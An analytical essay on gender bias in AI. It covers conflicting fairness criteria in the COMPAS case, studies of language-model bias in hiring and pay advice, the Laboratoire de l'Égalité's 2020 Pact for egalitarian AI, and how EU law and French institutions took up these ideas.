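Bernheim and Vincent's statement that no perfectly fair algorithm exists has a mathematical basis. A fairness criterion, or definition, is a mathematical condition that a system's decisions must meet to count as fair between groups. They refer to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who explored 21 such definitions. In *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018), he argues that the definitions carry values and that satisfying one can mean giving up another. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, applied twenty definitions to a single case and found that it could count as fair under some and unfair under others.

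Bernheim and Vincent introduce the subject with "Machine Bias", the American news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. This program, made by the company Northpointe, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) gives the method and figures. The reporters followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years and treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

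Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly given a higher-risk score to 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white ones as low risk. Northpointe replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. By ProPublica's own figures, 63 per cent of Black defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended, against 59 per cent of white ones. The two sides were applying different fairness criteria to the same results.

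An invented hiring case makes the conflict easier to see. A program selects from two groups of 100 applicants each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Selected applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Selected and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified applicants the program misses | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unqualified applicants the program selects | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

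The program is equally reliable for both groups and misses the same share of qualified people. Yet an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be accepted as one from group B. This happens because the groups have different base rates, the share of people in a group who have the property being predicted. In group A, 50 per cent of people are qualified, compared with 20 per cent in group B.

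The general rule takes only a few steps. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of selected people who are qualified, and *m* the share of qualified people whom the program misses. Out of *N* applicants, the program selects *pN*(1 − *m*) qualified ones. For each of these it also selects (1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified ones. Dividing the number of unqualified people it selects by all the unqualified applicants, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the share of them who get through:

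*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the program selects no unqualified people or no qualified ones. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes this conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value.

The employer can remove one inequality only by creating another. It could select 12 more unqualified people from group B, which would raise the share of that group's unqualified applicants who are selected to 20 per cent (16 of 80). But then only 16 of the 32 people selected from group B would be qualified, and a manager would have reason to trust the program less when it recommends someone from that group. Selecting equal numbers from both groups would cause a similar problem, because group B has only 20 qualified applicants.

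The formula doesn't show which inequality matters most. A wrongly selected applicant gains a job, while a defendant wrongly given a high score may lose their freedom. The formula also takes the base rates as given. ProPublica counted new charges rather than new crimes, and an employer's records of who was "qualified" may reflect past prejudice. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in preparing the data also raised the calculated reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This affected the reliability figures but had little effect on the error rates that were ProPublica's main criticism.

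ProPublica's analysis also includes a finding about gender that would have suited the book well. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended, against 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. Using the same test for everyone overstated women's risk, so ignoring sex is not always fairer.

### Hiring and pay advice from language models

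Amazon's program learned from one company's records. Employers can now give CVs to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which have learned from vast amounts of text. If these models simply reproduced the stereotypes in that text, they should favour men.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether language models favour men or women when screening job applicants. The researchers took about 6,000 American advertisements for entry-level jobs, created applicants who differed only in their names, and asked each model whether to invite them to a telephone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended interviewing men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to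 correct the models' behaviour after initial training may explain the reversal, but they did not test this. They consider a preference for either sex unfair.

Another large study, *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), found the opposite tendency. Researchers used 332,044 real job advertisements and asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most of the models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs, and women did worse in occupations where men are the majority. The models and the task differed from those of Gao and colleagues. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, reviews earlier tests, most of which found a preference for women. It suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on the wording of the job advertisement. Bernheim and Vincent's example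 of penalised CVs is therefore no longer a reliable description of hiring programs in general.

Their claim about lower pay has held up better. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on CVs that were identical except for the names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women, but five of the seven suggested lower pay for them. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, much smaller than the American pay gap of 16 cents.

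Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, found a similar pattern in newer models by asking them for advice on behalf of job candidates. In 80,000 queries to four models, only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models advised men to ask for higher salaries than women, with an average gap of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation help higher priority for men, although the queries included no information about children or personal preferences. Born and colleagues did not study whether people follow such advice, so its effect on actual pay is unknown.

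Three of these models were also tested in Gao and colleagues' hiring study. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated women and men alike in hiring, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. But all three advised men to ask for more money, a difference that an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

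## The proposed remedies and how the book was used

In their slides, Bernheim and Vincent call AI "a lever for equality" and give examples of how it could measure inequality and reduce it.

### Films and Wikipedia

Bernheim and Vincent's example of measurement is a Google project on women in films. Such a program finds the faces in each frame, estimates whether each is a woman's or a man's, and adds up the screen time for each sex. It can do the same with voices. A person could time one film by hand, but a program can time hundreds and show whether the gap between women and men is closing. In the Pact, the Laboratoire de l'égalité proposes measuring speaking time in the media and in meetings in the same way.

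The results depend on how accurately the program identifies sex. Suppose women and men are each on screen for 60 minutes. In Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, IBM's 2017 product misjudged the sex of 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and 12 per cent of darker-skinned men. If it made the same errors on a film whose actors all had darker skin, it would count women as on screen for 46 of the 120 minutes, or 39 per cent. With lighter-skinned actors the figure would be 47 per cent, so the program would report a difference between two films that give women the same time. Someone therefore has to check a sample by hand first.

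For Wikipedia, the slides mention the physicist Jess Wade, who writes biographies of women scientists, and a *Wired* article on using AI for the same purpose. A program can compare the names in newspapers and scientific papers with existing articles, list the people who are missing and draft a text for a volunteer to check. Its newspaper search will miss women whom newspapers did not cover. According to the Laboratoire, fewer than 20 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Even at 20 per cent, editors would have to add 60 biographies of women, and none of men, for every 100 existing biographies to reach half.

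### Proposing as many women as men for a job

The slides go further with the idea of "encoding equality". One suggestion is a program that recommends as many women as men for a given job. Suppose 100 people apply, the employer will interview 10, and the program's scores are spread in the same way among women and men. Picking the 10 highest scores gives everyone a 10 per cent chance of an interview on average. An equal shortlist changes these chances when the numbers of applicants are unequal:

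| Applicants | Shortlist | A woman's chance of an interview | A man's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 women, 50 men | 5 women, 5 men | 10% | 10% |
| 20 women, 80 men | 5 women, 5 men | 25% | 6.3% |
| 5 women, 95 men | 5 women, 5 men | 100% | 5.3% |

In the last case, every woman gets an interview, whether or not she is qualified. With only three women, the employer can't fill the list and would have to interview fewer men or look for more women. For a job that attracts mostly women, the same rule favours men.

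The effect on who gets the job depends on the interviews. With 20 women and 80 men, an employer who hires the applicant with the highest score will hire the same person from either list, because that person is on both. Women will still get 20 per cent of such jobs. If the interviewer chose at random from the shortlist, women's share would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Real interviews fall somewhere in between, because interviewers learn things that are not on the CV.

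An equal shortlist is most useful when the scores are biased. If a program has pushed every woman out of the top ten, the rule puts five back without anyone having to find the cause of the bias. But the rule doesn't correct the scores. A program that marks down the word "women's", as Amazon's did, will also do so when it compares women with each other, so the interviews will go to the women whose CVs look most like men's. The rule also doesn't affect the salary the employer offers.

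The Laboratoire's version in the Pact is less clear. It suggests giving a recruitment program 50 per cent women's CVs and 50 per cent men's, which could refer to the training data rather than the shortlist. Balancing the training data would not be enough, because the program could still learn that the employer had hired a smaller share of the women than of the men.

EU law can permit an equal shortlist. The EU treaty allows member states to give the under-represented sex specific advantages at work, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited these. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a sufficiently qualified woman ahead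 of a better-qualified man.

The closest precedent is *Badeck* (2000), on a public service law in the German state of Hesse. Where women were under-represented, the employer had to interview at least as many women as men, or all the women who applied, provided they met the requirements of the post. The court accepted this because an interview gives a qualified woman an opportunity without deciding who gets the job. A program that always lists five women and five men would not meet these conditions, since it checks neither under-representation nor minimum qualifications. The treaty's exception is also for states, so a private employer would need to check what national law permits.

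### From the book to the Pact

After the book came out, the Laboratoire set up a working group with Bernheim and Vincent, associations, and companies including the car maker Renault and the energy company Engie. ActuIA's *The Equality Laboratory, in partnership with Renault and Engie* (2020) reports that the Laboratoire presented the resulting Pact in May 2020 at ExplorIA, an online event run by the collective Impact AI. Vincent took part, and Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs, called on everyone involved in AI to put the Pact into practice. Annie Batlle, who directs the book's series, wrote the Pact, and the credits acknowledge Microsoft's support. Companies that make or use AI therefore helped draw up demands on companies, which may be one reason the Laboratoire relies so much on voluntary commitments.

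The Pact has four parts:

1. Changing data and algorithms so that AI does not produce sexist results.
2. Creating an ethical framework through research, audits and labels.
3. Appointing as many women as men in AI, at every level and in every occupation.
4. Giving tasks to politicians, schools and researchers, companies, associations and the media.

The Laboratoire put the technical measures first because they could work quickly and few people knew about them, but it did not rank the four parts.

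The most practical demand in Laboratoire de l'Égalité's *Pact for an Egalitarian Artificial Intelligence between Women and Men* is for data broken down by sex in every field, from health to transport, because "what is not counted does not exist" (English version). Collection would be compulsory for all public projects.

The Laboratoire also wants regular audits of how companies build AI, covering who did what and which databases and code they used. Its example is Apple's credit card, which reportedly gave women lower limits than men even though the program did not use the customer's sex. The Laboratoire attributes this to women's lower use of credit in the past but cites no source. New York's financial regulator examined the lending data and reported in 2021 finding no unlawful discrimination. The example still supports the demand for audits, because only someone with access to the data could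 settle the dispute.

A fair-AI label would certify databases, algorithms and organisations, and public and private buyers would use it to choose suppliers in calls for tenders. This would give companies a financial reason to act. However, the Laboratoire tells developers to correct a program until its results are "neutral" or non-discriminatory, without specifying a fairness criterion. Such criteria conflict, so two certifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same program.

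The fourth demand is for women to hold 50 per cent of the places in all strategic AI bodies within three years, including research, steering and ethics committees. This is hard to reconcile with Bernheim and Vincent's article in Hommes & Libertés, where they hope for a society that treats diversity as a source of innovation "rather than as a quota to fill". The target would also be hard to meet with specialists alone. If a company has 20 women and 80 men working on AI, and five committees of ten people, the 20 women would have to fill 25 places, while the 80 men shared the other 25. The Laboratoire answers that committee members don't all have to be experts. That makes the target easier to reach, but a committee could then consist of male engineers and women from other departments, with men still making the technical decisions.

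Changes in teaching look more promising. According to the Laboratoire, women make up nearly 40 per cent of computing students at the engineering school INSA Lyon, far above the 13 per cent that Gaudel and Rozoy reported for such schools in 2012. At Carnegie Mellon University, the two-year dropout rate fell from 60 to 10 per cent after the university changed its curriculum and added catch-up classes and a support network. The Laboratoire gives no source for these figures, and Carnegie Mellon made several changes at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

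### What happened after the launch

The Laboratoire asked managers and technical teams to sign the Pact and set up a committee to measure its effects. The published versions thank partners and contributors but name no signatories. Neither Renault nor Engie seems to have published any results. A French website on women in digital work posted a copy of the Pact in September 2025, after the three-year deadline for reaching 50 per cent had passed, but that copy includes no results either.

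The idea of a label did spread. The Laboratoire signed a charter for inclusive AI by Arborus and the telecoms company Orange. Arborus' *Charte internationale pour une I.A inclusive* (2025) describes the charter as a first step towards a label called GEEIS-AI. Two Lenovo managers from the Cercle InterElles, a women's network that contributed to the Pact, led another charter for non-sexist AI, which ActuIA says also includes a label and diverse teams. These initiatives show that the same circle of organisations shared the Laboratoire's aims, but not that the Pact changed any company's software or hiring.

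### Gender first, other discrimination later

The Laboratoire acknowledges that AI also reproduces discrimination by race, class and sexual orientation. It chose to focus on gender because its mission is equality between women and men at work, and it suggests that others could use the Pact as a basis for further tools.

Research on intersectionality challenges this order. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw formalised the concept in 1989 to show that courts overlooked Black women when they considered sex and race discrimination one after the other. In *L'Intelligence Artificielle, une approche intersectionnelle*, Marques (2022) applies the concept to AI and argues that sex, race and class shape one another, so their effects can't simply be added up. Marques does not discuss the Pact, but the objection applies to it.

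Buolamwini and Gebru's figures for Face++ support Marques. The product misjudged the sex of 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 6.0 per cent of lighter-skinned women, a difference of 5.2 points. For darker-skinned men the error rate was 0.7 per cent, so darker skin alone seemed to make almost no difference. Adding the two effects predicts an error rate of 5.9 per cent for darker-skinned women, but the real figure was 34.5 per cent. A tool for gender followed by a separate tool for race could miss most of this problem.

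Bernheim and Vincent took a broader view than the Pact. Their article's face recognition example centers on darker-skinned women, and the description of Bernheim's PSL lecture mentions racist as well as gender bias. The Laboratoire could keep its focus on gender and still answer much of the objection by asking auditors to report results for different groups of women.

Marques also doubts that technical solutions can fix social problems. This criticism comes from an analysis of 115 English-language recommendations on AI ethics, which found that they use broad principles and are often vague about how to apply them. The analysis relies largely on word frequencies, and Marques accepts that the texts need a closer reading. The criticism applies more to the Pact's instruction to "clean" databases and algorithms of all gender bias than to its proposals on teaching, harassment and career guidance.

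### What EU law requires today

The EU's AI Act classes tools for recruitment and candidate selection as high-risk, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains. Their makers will have to detect, prevent and correct bias likely to lead to discrimination. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules for employment now start on 2 December 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than expected.

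| The Laboratoire's demand | Closest rule in the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check data and algorithms for gender bias | Makers of recruitment tools must detect, prevent and correct bias | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Train people who make or use AI | Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI | Applies, in a weakened form |
| Use a fairness label in tenders | No fairness label | No equivalent |
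| Give women 50% of places in strategic bodies | No such quota | No equivalent |

The training rule is weaker because companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to support that knowledge. The rule also covers AI in general, while the Laboratoire wanted training on gender bias. Even after 2027, the Act will let makers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance, so it will not provide the outside check that a label could.

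Ordinary equality law already prohibits employers and software makers from discriminating. The Défenseur des droits relied on the concept of indirect discrimination in its 2025 ruling on Facebook's job advertisements.

A new provision in the amended Act could help with the intersectional objection. It allows more companies, including those that only use an AI system, to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive, but not sex, so a company could already compare women with men, but it may need the new provision to check how its program treats Black women.

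EU law has also gone further than the Pact, as the Act's new prohibitions cover AI systems for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union describes this as a form of sexual violence that affects women in particular. The prohibitions start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Laboratoire did not mention this use of AI in 2020.

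### Schools, institutions and a comic exhibition

The book's documented reception is mainly educational and institutional, and includes no reviews in the French press or academic journals. Marques lists the book in a bibliography but does not discuss it. Bernheim and Vincent wrote the article in *Hommes & Libertés*, the periodical of the French human rights league (Ligue des droits de l'Homme), so it shows that the league gave them a platform but is not an independent assessment of the book.

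Bernheim and Vincent designed their material to circulate. Their slides offer videos, an exhibition and a comic by Marine Spaak, which anyone may share with credit. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, hosts the slides and the Pact in French and English. Bernheim also lectured on the subject to doctoral students at PSL.

Onisep adapted the argument for pupils choosing a career, shifting the emphasis from how to build fair programs to why girls should consider working in AI. Its text adds the example of voice assistants with women's names and voices, one of which answered a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could". The text presents hiring many more women as one solution, concludes that AI is a promising field for them, and includes links to classroom activities.

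The 2021 Bordeaux exhibition *Des Elles pour le Numérique* made a similar change. According to Baudon (2022), in *Exposition « Des Elles pour le Numérique »*, the exhibition originated with the organisers of the RoboCup robotics competition in Bordeaux, who wanted one on the subject. The comics collective Croc en Jambe drew it for the city's metropolitan authority and the university. It opened on 8 November 2021 at the university's technology institute. Bordeaux's computing research laboratory also showed it the next day, during a talk by Isabelle Collet on women and computing, and the drawings then travelled to other venues.

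The booklet has five themes: childhood, sexism in computing courses and jobs, the consequences of women's absence, geek culture, and forgotten pioneers such as the programmer Grace Hopper. Biased algorithms are only part of the third theme. Bordeaux Métropole and Université de Bordeaux write in it that algorithms reproduce inequalities "without being able to correct them", which leaves out Bernheim and Vincent's case for using AI to promote equality.
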